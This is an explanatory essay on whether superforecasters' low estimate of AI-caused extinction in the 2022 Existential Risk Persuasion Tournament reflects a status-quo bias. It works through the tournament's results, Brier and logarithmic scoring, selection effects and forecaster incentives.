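# Are Superforecasters Biased Toward the Status Quo on AI Extinction Risk?

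## Who are superforecasters, and what did they forecast about AI extinction?

Superforecasters are people whose probability estimates for world events have been more accurate than those of nearly all other forecasters, over many questions with checkable answers. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research programme that the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran from the University of Pennsylvania. The project gave it to roughly the most accurate 2% of its volunteers. Eighty-nine superforecasters joined a 2022 tournament about threats to human survival. Their median estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the median among the tournament's AI specialists was 3%.

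Which number deserves more trust depends largely on what superforecasters have been shown to predict well. They earned their record on questions that mostly closed within a year. Critics suspect that forecasters score well on such questions by expecting little change, and that this habit lowers their estimates for an event that has never happened. This would be status-quo bias, which means giving change a lower probability than the evidence warrants. A forecaster with good grounds for expecting little change is not biased in this sense, however low the estimate.

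### The Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, held a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based groups entered, and each had to recruit forecasters, collect their probabilities and combine them into one forecast per question. IARPA asked about 500 questions, nearly all on geopolitics and economics. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) mentions events in the East China Sea and leadership turnover in Russia and Zimbabwe among the subjects. Every question had a deadline and an outcome that anyone could check, such as whether a named president would still hold office on a given date. Most deadlines fell within a year, and many within a few months.

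The contest scored forecasts every day, so it rewarded groups for being right early. The winner was the group that moved its probabilities fastest toward 1 for events that later happened and toward 0 for events that didn't, while avoiding the heavy penalty for being nearly certain and wrong. The Good Judgment Project won. According to *Forecasting tournaments*, its best methods for combining forecasts were on the right side of 50/50 in 86.2% of all daily forecasts. Some questions had an answer that most informed people would guess, so the project's margins over other forecasters are better evidence of its accuracy. Its methods beat the other groups by 40% and the plain average of a control group, whose members worked alone and without training, by 60%. No single forecaster achieved these margins, which are for the combined forecasts.

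The project was an experiment as well as an entry, and it randomly assigned volunteers to different working conditions. Some got training in probability, including how to look for comparable past cases and average several estimates. Some worked in teams and some alone. Both training and teamwork improved accuracy. After the first year, the project selected the top 2% by score, regardless of credentials, and put them in elite teams. They were the first superforecasters.

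About 70% of the superforecasters in one year kept the rank in the next. If the scores had been pure luck, only about 2% would have, so this is strong evidence that something about these people or their methods lasts. But the 70% reflects more than individual talent, because superforecasters also benefited from working in elite teams, with better colleagues than the people competing for their rank had.

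### How a forecast earns its score

The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a president will leave office by June, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the president leaves and 0.8² = 0.64 if the president stays. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. The statistician David Aldous notes that tournaments use twice the squared error, so these forecasts would score 0.08, 1.28 and 0.5. The doubling doesn't change anyone's rank, but it can confuse people who compare published scores.

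Because the errors are squared, forecasters do best by stating what they believe. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 10% chance and says so can expect a score of 0.09. Saying 0% or 20% instead would raise the expected score to 0.10. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

A forecaster is well calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies, so about 10% of the events given a 10% chance happen. Calibration is only part of accuracy. If one government in ten falls each year, someone who gives every government a 10% chance of falling will be perfectly calibrated but won't identify which governments are more likely to fall.

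That one-in-ten figure is a base rate, or how often a given kind of event has happened in comparable past cases. Forecasting from a base rate is called taking the outside view. The inside view starts from the causal details of the case at hand, such as a split coalition or a sick president. Tetlock advises starting with the outside view and then adjusting.

On one question in the 2022 tournament, the inside view led most forecasters to lower an alarming estimate from the outside view. The question was whether a natural pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the teams most commonly put the historical rate at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, and several calculated that this implies a roughly 20% to 24% chance by 2100. Most forecasters then went lower, citing vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance,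 and the superforecasters' median ended at 3.63%.

The historical count of human extinctions caused by AI is zero, and it would be zero whether the risk were large or small, because nobody would be left to record one. A forecaster who wants an outside view therefore has to use the base rate for some other class of events, such as new technologies, past predictions of doom, or species that met a more capable competitor. These classes give very different estimates, and a tournament score can't show which one is right.

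### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, as Williams reports in an FRI write-up. Rose Hadshar's summary of the AI results, also for FRI, reverses the two numbers. This is an error, since the full 2023 report gives 80 experts and Hadshar's own table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.

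Some of the superforecasters had earned the title in the Good Judgment Project. The rest were top performers in later tournaments run by Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project. All of them had qualified on short-range questions. Of the 80 experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run risks to humanity in general. FRI found some of the experts through organisations that already work on existential risk, so they are not a representative sample of their fields. Below, "domain experts" on an AI question means only the AI specialists.

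The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, announced questions over three time horizons: under three years, ten years, and thirty years or more. FRI included the shortest-term questions partly so that it could later compare participants' near-term accuracy with their views about the far future.

Forecasting had four stages. Participants first worked alone, giving probabilities and written reasons. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The third stage mixed the two groups, and in the fourth, each team could read what another team had written before its members gave their final forecasts. Each team kept a shared page with the strongest argument for its median forecast and possible reasons for a higher or lower one.

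FRI paid for good forecasts and for persuasive reasons. It could not wait for the outcomes of questions that looked past 2030, so for those it used reciprocal scoring, which paid forecasters more for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

The definitions set high thresholds. A catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, which today means more than 800 million deaths. The Second World War killed about 3% of humanity. An AI disaster that killed a hundred million people would be the worst event in living memory but would not count as a catastrophe. Extinction means a world population below 5,000, so it would still count as extinction if a few small groups of people survived.

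### The estimates

The table's medians for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the post that introduced the 2023 report, and its medians for AI come from Hadshar.

| Chance by 2100 (median) | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
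| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

A 0.38% chance is about 1 in 260, and a 3% chance is about 1 in 33. The experts' figure comes from only 29 people. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, likewise reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the generalists, most of all about AI in the long run.

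Superforecasters rated AI the largest extinction risk on their list, so their low forecast of 0.38% doesn't mean they were dismissing AI in particular. They gave nuclear war a 0.074% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and engineered pathogens 0.01%. They thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, at 4% compared with about 2%. When FRI asked participants how they would split an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 additional researchers, among efforts to reduce these risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

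Superforecasters and domain experts seem to have disagreed mainly about whether AI will cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and less about whether such a catastrophe would lead to extinction. The experts' median probability of catastrophe was more than five times as high, which accounts for most of the eightfold gap on extinction. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of how likely they thought extinction would be if an AI catastrophe happened. It is between one in six and one in five for superforecasters and one in four for experts. The estimate is rough because the two medians need not come from the same person. For nuclear war, the superforecasters' ratio is under 2%, which fits the common view that a nuclear war could kill billions and still leave survivors in many places.

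Superforecasters and experts differed most, in relative terms, about the near future. The superforecasters' median probability of AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, and the experts' was 0.02%, which is 200 times as high. For 2050 the medians were 0.03% and 1.1%, a ratio of about 37, and for 2100 the ratio was 8. Superforecasters put more than nine tenths of this century's risk after 2050, while experts put less than two thirds of it there. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how soon dangerous AI might arrive. Expecting it later lowers a forecaster's estimate of the risk by 2100, even if the forecaster thinks such systems would be very dangerous. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

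Estimates this small may also depend on the format in which people give them. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked members of the public about extinction, answers in the form "1 in so many" were about six orders of magnitude lower than answers in percentages, as a reader pointed out under FRI's announcement. An FRI employee, replying in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee guessed that it would be weaker among tournament participants, because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. This is plausible, but the team had not thought much about the effect when it designed the tournament, and even a much weaker version could change a figure like 0.38% substantially.

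People who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risk. Knowledge of machine learning can hardly explain why someone worries more about nuclear war, so at least some of the variation probably reflects a general outlook on how fragile civilisation is, which would influence low estimates as much as high ones.

FRI had hoped that the experts and superforecasters would learn from each other. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, wrote that the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction so that they would converge on good answers, but that they did not converge. Their forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 were nearly as far apart at the end as at the start. Karger and colleagues wrote, in much the same terms as the 2023 report, that neither side had materially changed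 the other's views after four months of discussion, even with money offered for good arguments.

The format may explain some of this. Several participants left recollections under FRI's announcement. One said they had never had a conversation that changed minds in a comment thread where people reply hours or days apart, and had wanted to set up calls. Another remembered waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time discussion of the question had stalled, and knew teammates only as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the side with the higher estimates had fewer people left to argue for them. The recollections come from only a few volunteers, and a better forum might have changed little.

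Superforecasters and experts have scored about the same so far on the 38 of 172 questions with known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

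## What does the selection argument claim, and what would follow if it were right?

Critics of the low estimates seldom set out their whole case in order. Written as steps, it goes like this:

1. Tournament questions are short-range, and most of them end in the status-quo outcome, which is the answer under which the present state of affairs continues.
2. Scoring people on such questions picks out, or trains, forecasters who expect too little change.
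3. These forecasters bring the same habit to the question of AI extinction.
4. Their low estimates are therefore weak evidence that the risk is low.

The claim about scoring depends heavily on the word "too", because nearly every tournament question could end in the status quo without any superforecaster being biased.

Counting resolved questions shows how they usually end. Whether scoring favours people who expect too little change is a question partly about the mathematics of the scoring rule and partly about the geopolitical record. The record can show whether changes that superforecasters thought 10% likely happened more than 10% of the time, and whether superforecasters did better than a simple rule of always predicting no change.

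The claim that the habit carries over to AI is the hardest to test, because nobody can wait for forecasts of extinction to resolve. The closest available test is superforecasters' resolved forecasts of AI progress, which should have been too low if the habit of expecting too little change carries over. Their written reasons matter too, because someone who argues from the details of how AI might develop isn't relying on habit alone. It would also help to know the views of forecasters who were not selected for their short-range scores. The conclusion can't be tested directly. It follows from the other claims, and how weak the evidence becomes can be calculated from them.

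Even the AI forecasts may settle less than one would hope. In the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described comparing the third of XPT participants who worried most about AI with the third who worried least. Their median forecasts on short-run questions hardly differed, so the answers to those questions can't show which third was right about extinction. When more questions resolve in 2030, the institute plans to test whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on existential risk.

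Scott Alexander pointed out on Astral Codex Ten that superforecasters and experts in the XPT gave similar answers where the past offers a clear guide, as with global warming or how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency. They disagreed about things that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI catastrophe. A habit among superforecasters of expecting no change would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency among experts to exaggerate unprecedented dangers.

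### Where the bias might come from

Any status quo bias among superforecasters could come from who becomes one, what they learn from feedback, which questions tournaments include, or the lack of any reward for correctly predicting extinction. Critics often conflate these causes, although they require different evidence and different remedies.

One commenter in a forum debate about AI risk relied on a passage about superforecasters' "imperfect fit for long-term questions" from *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023), by Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety. Sempere offers both the selection of people and the training of habits as possible reasons for this imperfect fit, but he has not measured either.

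Sempere's example of selection is a world in which a large catastrophe, such as a pandemic, has a 2% chance of happening each year, so the average wait for one is fifty years. Until it comes, people who say 2% will have a slightly worse record than people who say roughly 0%. A tournament held during the quiet years would therefore tend to give its titles to the second group, even if nobody changed their mind. Sempere also suggests that forecasters may have adapted to a period of comparative technological stagnation, much as startups adapted to low interest rates.

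Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) made a similar complaint about scores in an appendix to *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, which tests language models on thousands of forecasting tournament questions. They wrote that current metrics penalise forecasters too little for ignoring rare disasters and don't greatly reward those who foresee them. They argued that where rare disasters dominate, the size of a forecaster's accumulated errors matters more than how often the forecaster is right. They wrote this before FRI published the XPT results, so they weren't trying to explain away those results. But the remark is brief and has no data behind it, and they did not work out whether it holds for the Brier score.

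Some evidence suggests that people who are good at short-term forecasting can still disagree about AI. Sempere says that the members of Samotsvety, whom he also considers good short-term forecasters, expected AI to be much more transformative than the superforecasters FRI recruited did. He takes this as a warning that results depend on which good forecasters one happens to ask.

Recruitment for the XPT may even have raised the superforecasters' median. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters had declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks and didn't expect to enjoy the questions. If many others stayed away for the same reasons, those who took part were more worried than superforecasters in general. But three refusals are weak evidence that many others did.

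Training differs from selection because it changes the forecasters themselves. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is useful advice for a question that closes in four months. Sempere worries that it could be bad advice over decades, just as people overestimate what they can do in a week and underestimate what they can do in ten years. He thinks this is especially insidious when forecasters can see that an intuition works but can't tell where it came from, because then they can't know when to drop it. Forecasters can predict, check and improve many times on short questions, but they can't do so even once in their careers on a question about 2100.

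The habit should grow stronger with experience if feedback teaches it, but it should show in a forecaster's very first predictions if tournaments merely select people who already have it. Some of it might also come from instruction, since the Good Judgment Project taught some of its volunteers to look for comparable past cases. Zou and colleagues say that superforecasters usually start from this outside view, and they criticize it for neglecting risks to a whole system.

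A weaker criticism, often made alongside these two, is that nobody knows whether people with short-range skill can forecast well over long ranges. Dickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser for this point. In a passage of *Superforecasting* that Sempere quotes, Tetlock recalled that in his earlier research the accuracy of expert predictions fell toward chance about five years out. This is a good reason to trust every long-range forecast less, but it differs from the selection argument, which needs something that pushes forecasts down. Forecasters who merely lacked skill would err in both directions, some far too high and some far too low.

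The choice of questions could mislead people even if no superforecaster were biased. According to Zou and colleagues, tournaments have proved useful for refining the probabilities of events that are between 5% and 95% likely. Organisers ask about possibilities they already have in mind, so they never ask about a danger that most people implicitly treat as a one-in-ten-million chance, even if a few people would put it at one in ten. A forecaster could answer every question perfectly and still have no track record on such dangers.

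Luisa Rodriguez raised a related worry with Karger in their interview, that superforecasters may be best at questions that resolve soon. Karger said that superforecasters had proved accurate in "regular times", and that someone who thinks AI is changing the world very fast might prefer to listen to people at the frontier of the field.

Nobody has a track record of forecasting probabilities as low as 0.38%, either. Zou and colleagues quote a 2013 paper in which Tetlock and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on rare and extreme events, say that no one had worked out how to run a tournament for probabilities below 1%. Tetlock returned to the problem in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), a proposal for a new generation of tournaments. The complaint about unasked questions applies to the earlier tournaments in which superforecasters earned their title, but not to the XPT, where FRI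 did ask about AI extinction. It is a reason to think the title is little evidence of accuracy on this question, not that the superforecasters' answer is too low.

### The missing reward

Nobody can collect a prize for having predicted human extinction. Dickens quotes a forum user, Linch, on how this might affect Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Linch said some people had joked about giving low probabilities on questions about existential risk because they wouldn't be scored if everyone were dead, and hoped they were only joking.

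The joke has a sound basis. Suppose a forecaster believes that extinction has a 10% chance. Under a proper scoring rule, the forecaster would normally do best by saying 10%. But if only survivors receive scores, saying 0% earns a perfect score whenever anyone is scored. The published number may then be far too low even if the forecaster's belief is accurate. Sempere describes the same problem for very good outcomes. If AI brings unimaginable wealth, a cash prize will be worth little to anyone who correctly predicted it, so forecasters have an incentive to say no.

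Alexander, who credits the objection to readers on his blog's subreddit, gave three replies on Astral Codex Ten. He said that most of the XPT's prize money rewarded persuasive arguments, forecasts of intermediate steps such as a limited nuclear exchange, and correct guesses about what other participants would say. He also thought that the tournament mostly amounted to asking people with good records for their honest impressions, and that at some point one has to trust them to give those. Finally, he argued that forecasters had hardly anything to gain by shading such low numbers, because humanity's survival to 2100 would barely show whether 0.4% or 3% was the better forecast. Survival would indeed favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03, since it is 99.62% likely on their median forecast and 97% likely on the experts'.

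Karger's description of the payments strengthens the second reply and makes the first less relevant. He told Rodriguez and Harris that on the long-run questions, participants first stated their own beliefs, and no payment depended on them. They then predicted what superforecasters and experts would say, and FRI rewarded accuracy on those predictions. The headline figures are mainly participants' own beliefs, so participants had no financial incentive either to understate the risk or to think hard about it.

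Paying people does seem to make them more careful on ordinary questions. Karger described an experiment in which 1,500 members of the public, in three equal groups, answered short-run questions. The unpaid group did worse than both the group paid according to the outcomes and the group paid according to how well they predicted superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups did about equally well. Paying people to predict superforecasters' answers can be done without knowing the outcomes, but it can't correct a bias that superforecasters share. If they all underestimate AI risk, the participant who predicts them best will give a low number too.

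The lack of a reward for correctly predicting extinction also doesn't explain why the two groups disagreed. Domain experts had no better chance of a reward, yet their median estimate was eight times as high. To explain the gap, a critic has to add that years of tournaments made superforecasters more used to answering with a score in mind, which is a version of the claim that feedback trains habits.

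### What a low estimate would still be worth

A numerical example shows how much evidence superforecasters' views still provide if the selection argument might be right. Suppose AI extinction is either very unlikely or a serious danger, and a reader thinks these two possibilities are equally probable before hearing what superforecasters say.

If superforecasters follow the evidence, they might give a low estimate with probability 0.9 in the low-risk world and 0.2 in the high-risk world. A low estimate is then 4.5 times as likely in the low-risk world. Multiplying the reader's old odds by this number, the likelihood ratio, gives the new odds. A reader who started at even odds would move to 4.5 to 1 in favor of low risk, or a probability of about 82%. If superforecasters instead give low estimates out of habit, with probability 0.9 in both worlds, the ratio is 1 and the reader's odds stay the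 same.

A reader who finds the two accounts equally plausible should average the probabilities (averaging the ratios would give the wrong answer). In the low-risk world the probability of a low estimate is 0.9 either way. In the high-risk world it is halfway between 0.2 and 0.9, or 0.55. Dividing 0.9 by 0.55 gives a ratio of about 1.6, which raises the belief in low risk from 50% to 62%. Other degrees of suspicion give these results:

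| Chance that habit rules | Chance of a low estimate in the high-risk world | Likelihood ratio | Belief in low risk afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.20 | 4.5 | 82% |
| 25% | 0.375 | 2.4 | 71% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 75% | 0.725 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 100% | 0.90 | 1 | 50% |

Even a one-in-four chance that habit determines the estimates lowers the ratio from 4.5 to 2.4, because most of the low estimates in the high-risk world would then come from habit.

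Alexander's own response to the XPT results was about the size shown in the middle row. He lowered his estimate of the chance of AI extinction from 33% to between 20% and 25%, which reduced his odds by a factor of 1.5 to 2. He reached the new estimate by introspection rather than calculation, and he was responding to the experts' numbers as well as the superforecasters'.

The example treats habit as all or nothing, but real bias could be partial. Superforecasters who halved the probability of anything unprecedented would still give higher numbers in a more dangerous world, and a reader who knew about the halving could double their numbers to correct for it. A correction of this kind would raise the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3% only if their habit cut estimates by a factor of about eight.

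Belief in low risk never drops below the reader's starting 50% anywhere in the table. Someone who started at 90% could accept every step of the selection argument and stay at 90%. A low estimate would be evidence of high risk only if superforecasters were more likely to give one when the danger was greater, and none of these critics claims that. The case for a high number has to come from reasons about AI itself. Dickens, for instance, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 50%, a figure he calls poorly thought out, and he expects superintelligent AI soon. Doubting the superforecasters only gives him a reason not to lower that figure.

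Even if the selection argument is right, the experts could still be wrong. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the true risk need not lie between the two groups' estimates. People may be so poor at telling a one-in-a-million chance from a 1% chance that the real risk is lower than either group said.

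## Can scores on short-range questions select for a habit of expecting no change?

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who expects too little change scores worse on average. This is the main defence of superforecasters against the claim that tournaments select or train people with a status-quo bias. The defence is correct, but it applies to averages over many questions and to forecasters who are equally good in every other way. Real tournaments are short, and their forecasters differ in more than their bias.

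### What a wrong probability costs

Suppose an event has a true probability p, meaning the best estimate anyone could make from the information available, and a forecaster states q. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)². Otherwise the score is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) reflects how unpredictable the event is and is the same for every forecaster. Only (q − p)², the expected loss from forecasting q instead of p, depends on the forecaster, and it is zero only when q equals p. Someone who gives a 4% chance to events that happen 10% of the time does worse than someone who says 10%, by an average of 0.0036 points per question. If the two are otherwise alike, the biased one will rank lower in a long enough tournament.

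On average, tournaments don't reward people for ignoring rare disasters. Sempere gives the example of a pandemic with a 2% chance each year. Compared with a forecaster who says 2%, one who says 0% gains 0.0004 points in every quiet year and loses 0.0396 in the year the pandemic comes. Over 49 quiet years the gains add up to 0.0196 points, about half the loss from a single pandemic. But the chance of four quiet years in a row, the length of the IARPA tournament, is 92%, so on this question alone the forecaster who says 0% would usually finish ahead.

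### Noise can cost more than bias

The formula penalizes consistent bias and random error in the same way, so a biased forecaster can beat an unbiased but erratic one. For example, a set of 100 questions might include 90 with a 5% chance of change and 10 with a 50% chance. One forecaster knows the true probabilities and halves them all. On the 90 questions she says 2.5% and loses 0.025² = 0.000625 points per question, or 0.056 in total. On the other 10 she says 25% and loses 0.25² = 0.0625 points per question, or 0.625 in total. Her expected loss over all 100 questions is about 0.68 points.

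Her rival is unbiased but has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 (the square root of his average squared error). On the 50% questions, he says 40% or 60% at random. On the 5% questions, he can't go ten points too low, so his errors have to be lopsided. He might say 0% four times out of five and 25% the other time, which averages 5%. He loses an average of 0.1² = 0.01 points per question, or 1.0 point in total, so the forecaster who expects too little change can expect to finish ahead of him.

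The table compares them with some other forecasters. Everyone's score also includes 6.775 points that nobody can avoid.

| Forecaster | Loss on 90 unlikely changes | Loss on 10 even chances | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States every true probability | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Divides the small probabilities by eight, gets the rest right | 0.172 | 0 | 0.172 |
| Halves every probability | 0.056 | 0.625 | 0.681 |
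| Unbiased, with random errors of 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| Says 0% to everything | 0.225 | 2.500 | 2.725 |

People who assume that nothing ever happens do worst by a wide margin, so a tournament like this would weed them out. A bias that affects only small probabilities is much harder to weed out. Dividing small probabilities by eight, roughly enough to turn 3% into 0.38%, loses less on these questions than being off by five points at random on every question, which would lose 0.25.

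The forecaster who halves every probability beats her erratic rival on average, but that result depends on the numbers in the example. She would lose on average if more than 15 of the 100 questions were even chances, or if his typical error were below about 0.083. Even with the example's numbers, she would beat him in only about 63% of such tournaments, because chance can outweigh her average lead of 0.3 points. She would beat a perfect forecaster about 17% of the time, mostly when no more than three of the ten even-chance events happened.

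The example also doesn't show that winners are more biased than the people they beat. If bias and erratic judgement were unrelated, top scorers would tend to have less of both. Selection could still favour a bias toward the status quo if people with that bias are also less erratic. That is plausible, because forecasts that stay close to zero on unlikely events can't vary much.

Selection could also favor forecasters who lean low, because squared-error scoring penalizes overestimating a small probability more than underestimating it by the same factor. If the true probability is 5%, a forecast eight times too low has a squared error of 0.0019, while a forecast eight times too high, at 40%, has a squared error of 0.1225, or 64 times as much. Suppose a tournament's entrants are as likely to exaggerate small risks by some factor as to understate them by the same factor. The exaggerators will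 drop down the ranking much faster, and the people left at the top will lean low as a group. This seems to me the best mathematical case for the selection argument, because it doesn't require the biased forecasters to be better at anything else.

Forecasters could also learn the same lean toward no change from feedback. Suppose the erratic forecaster notices that most of his alarms are false and starts halving his estimates on the unlikely changes. He now says 0% or 12.5%, which cuts his total loss from 1.0 to 0.38, even though he gives an average of 2.5% to events that happen 5% of the time. Always saying 5% would lower his loss further, but he would need to know the base rate to do that, and he can notice false alarms without knowing it.

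### Telling 3% from 0.38%

Suppose a tournament has many independent questions about events that each have a 3% chance of happening. One forecaster always answers 3% and another always answers 0.38%, which are the two groups' median forecasts for AI extinction. The accurate forecaster's expected advantage per question is (0.03 − 0.0038)² = 0.000686.

Luck swamps an advantage this small. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives a formula for how much the gap between two forecasters' Brier scores varies by chance. For forecasts q and q′, the variance per question is 4p(1 − p)(q − q′)². The standard deviation here is 2 × 0.0262 × √(0.03 × 0.97) = 0.00894, about 13 times the advantage. Over N questions the advantage grows in proportion to N, but the luck grows only with the square root of N. The advantage reaches two standard deviations, where the worse forecaster leads only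 about 2% of the time, when

N = (2 × 0.00894 / 0.000686)² ≈ 680.

That is more than the roughly 500 questions in the whole IARPA tournament, and those questions covered events of every likelihood and often overlapped in subject. With 100 questions about events that each have a 3% chance, a forecaster whose estimates are eight times too low scores better than an accurate one 19% of the time, whenever fewer than two of the events happen. The opposite mistake takes far fewer questions to detect. If the true chance were 0.38%, roughly 90 questions would be enough to show that a forecaster who says 3% is wrong.

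The logarithmic score does somewhat better. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so higher is better. When one of the 3% events happens, the accurate forecaster gains ln(0.03/0.0038) = 2.066 on the other. When it doesn't, the accurate forecaster falls behind by ln(0.9962/0.97) = 0.0267. The average advantage is 0.03 × 2.066 − 0.97 × 0.0267 = 0.0361, and the standard deviation is (2.066 + 0.0267) × √(0.03 × 0.97) = 0.357. The same calculation then gives

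N = (2 × 0.357 / 0.0361)² ≈ 390.

Both scores use the same information, which is how many of the events happened. Under the Brier score, the 3% forecaster leads if more than 1.69% of the events happen, while under the logarithmic score the threshold is 1.27%. The lower threshold makes the 3% forecaster more likely to win when 3% is right, but also more likely to win by luck when 0.38% is right.

For rarer events, the choice of score matters less than the lack of data. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, compared forecasts of 0.1% and 0.033% over 10,000 cases, and declared a winner only if a confidence interval for the score difference excluded zero. When the true probability was 0.1%, they could declare a winner only 21% of the time with the Brier score and 30% with the logarithmic score. They almost never picked the wrong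 forecast.

Statisticians disagree about whether the Brier score's leniency toward very low forecasts is a fault. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, gives the example of an event with a 10% chance. A forecast of 0% gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 25%, even though 0% rules the event out and 25% is only somewhat too high. Jewson concludes that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. Serafini and colleagues find more generally that when the true probability is below 50%, a forecast of 0% beats any forecast more than twice the true probability, but they think the right score depends on what the forecasts are for. If overconfidence could lead to deaths, they lean toward the logarithmic score. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) also recommends the logarithmic score to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely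 low probabilities.

The size of the difference follows from MacKay's formulas. The Brier score gives a small error of a given number of percentage points the same penalty at any probability. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty at probability p is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), so it penalizes the same error about 8.6 times as much at 3% as at 50%.

A practical drawback of the logarithmic score is that a single forecast of 0% for something that then happens scores minus infinity. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) found that forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% were not uncommon on the public site Good Judgment Open. The researchers kept the Brier score partly because they saw no principled way to adjust such forecasts. Tetlock has nonetheless proposed logarithmic scoring for tournaments about rare risks.

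### Who ends up at the top

These comparisons involve two forecasters at a time, but a tournament picks a few winners from hundreds or thousands. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated tournaments of 100 questions with true probabilities spread evenly from 5% to 95%. When two forecasters competed, the more accurate one usually won. Someone with a typical error of 10 percentage points beat someone with an error of 20 points 92% of the time. When 300 forecasters competed at once, with typical errors ranging from 0 to 30 points, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate forecaster never won.

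The best forecasters in this simulation give nearly identical answers and get nearly identical scores. Those with errors of around 10 points do worse on average, but their errors differ, and a few happen to err toward the outcome on most questions. When Aldous made everyone less accurate, with errors from 15 to 45 points, better forecasters won more often, though still less often than one might expect.

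In one version of the simulation, half the forecasters always erred upward and half always erred downward, with typical errors again ranging from 0 to 30 points. A near-top forecaster was likely to win when events happened about as often as their probabilities implied. When events happened unusually often or unusually rarely, some of the biased forecasters won by luck. So if a tournament covers a period when unusually little happens, some of its winners will be people who always expect too little to happen.

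Aldous admits that the model is too simple. It treats errors as independent, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction on a given question. Shared errors would probably leave fewer lucky outliers. Luck also can't easily explain why most superforecasters kept their rank from one year to the next. Aldous still thinks the assumption that a high rank shows ability should be questioned, and suggests that if selection contributed less than the Good Judgment researchers believed, training must have contributed more. A stable bias could also last from year to year, so persistently high scores are much stronger evidence against luck than against a lean toward the status quo among people who are skilled in other ways.

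### When forecasters compete for more than points

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if forecasters care about their expected score. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes several ways real platforms departed from this condition, which don't all push forecasts in the same direction.

Some platforms let people choose their questions. A forecaster who wants to lower her average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every question with a true probability between 10% and 90%. Even if she knew that probability exactly, her expected score on the question would be above 0.09 and would tend to raise her average. This rewards people for sticking to near-certain questions, and on most of those the safe answer is no change. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* avoids the problem by comparing each forecaster with others who answered the same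 question.

The flaw that Sempere and Lawsen found in the scoring on Good Judgment Open, where the company recruits new superforecasters, works the other way. The site averaged a forecaster's score over the time a question was open, but a question closed early if the event happened. Suppose that an event has a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks of a year-long question and can't happen after that. If it happens, those two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who states q for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards has an expected score of

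0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q²,

which is lowest at q = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.0346), or about 74%. Someone who believed 10% would do best by saying 74%. This rewards people for expecting change, at least early on. Sempere and Lawsen point to a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, on which the crowd's early forecasts were too high in just this way, though they don't think anyone did it deliberately.

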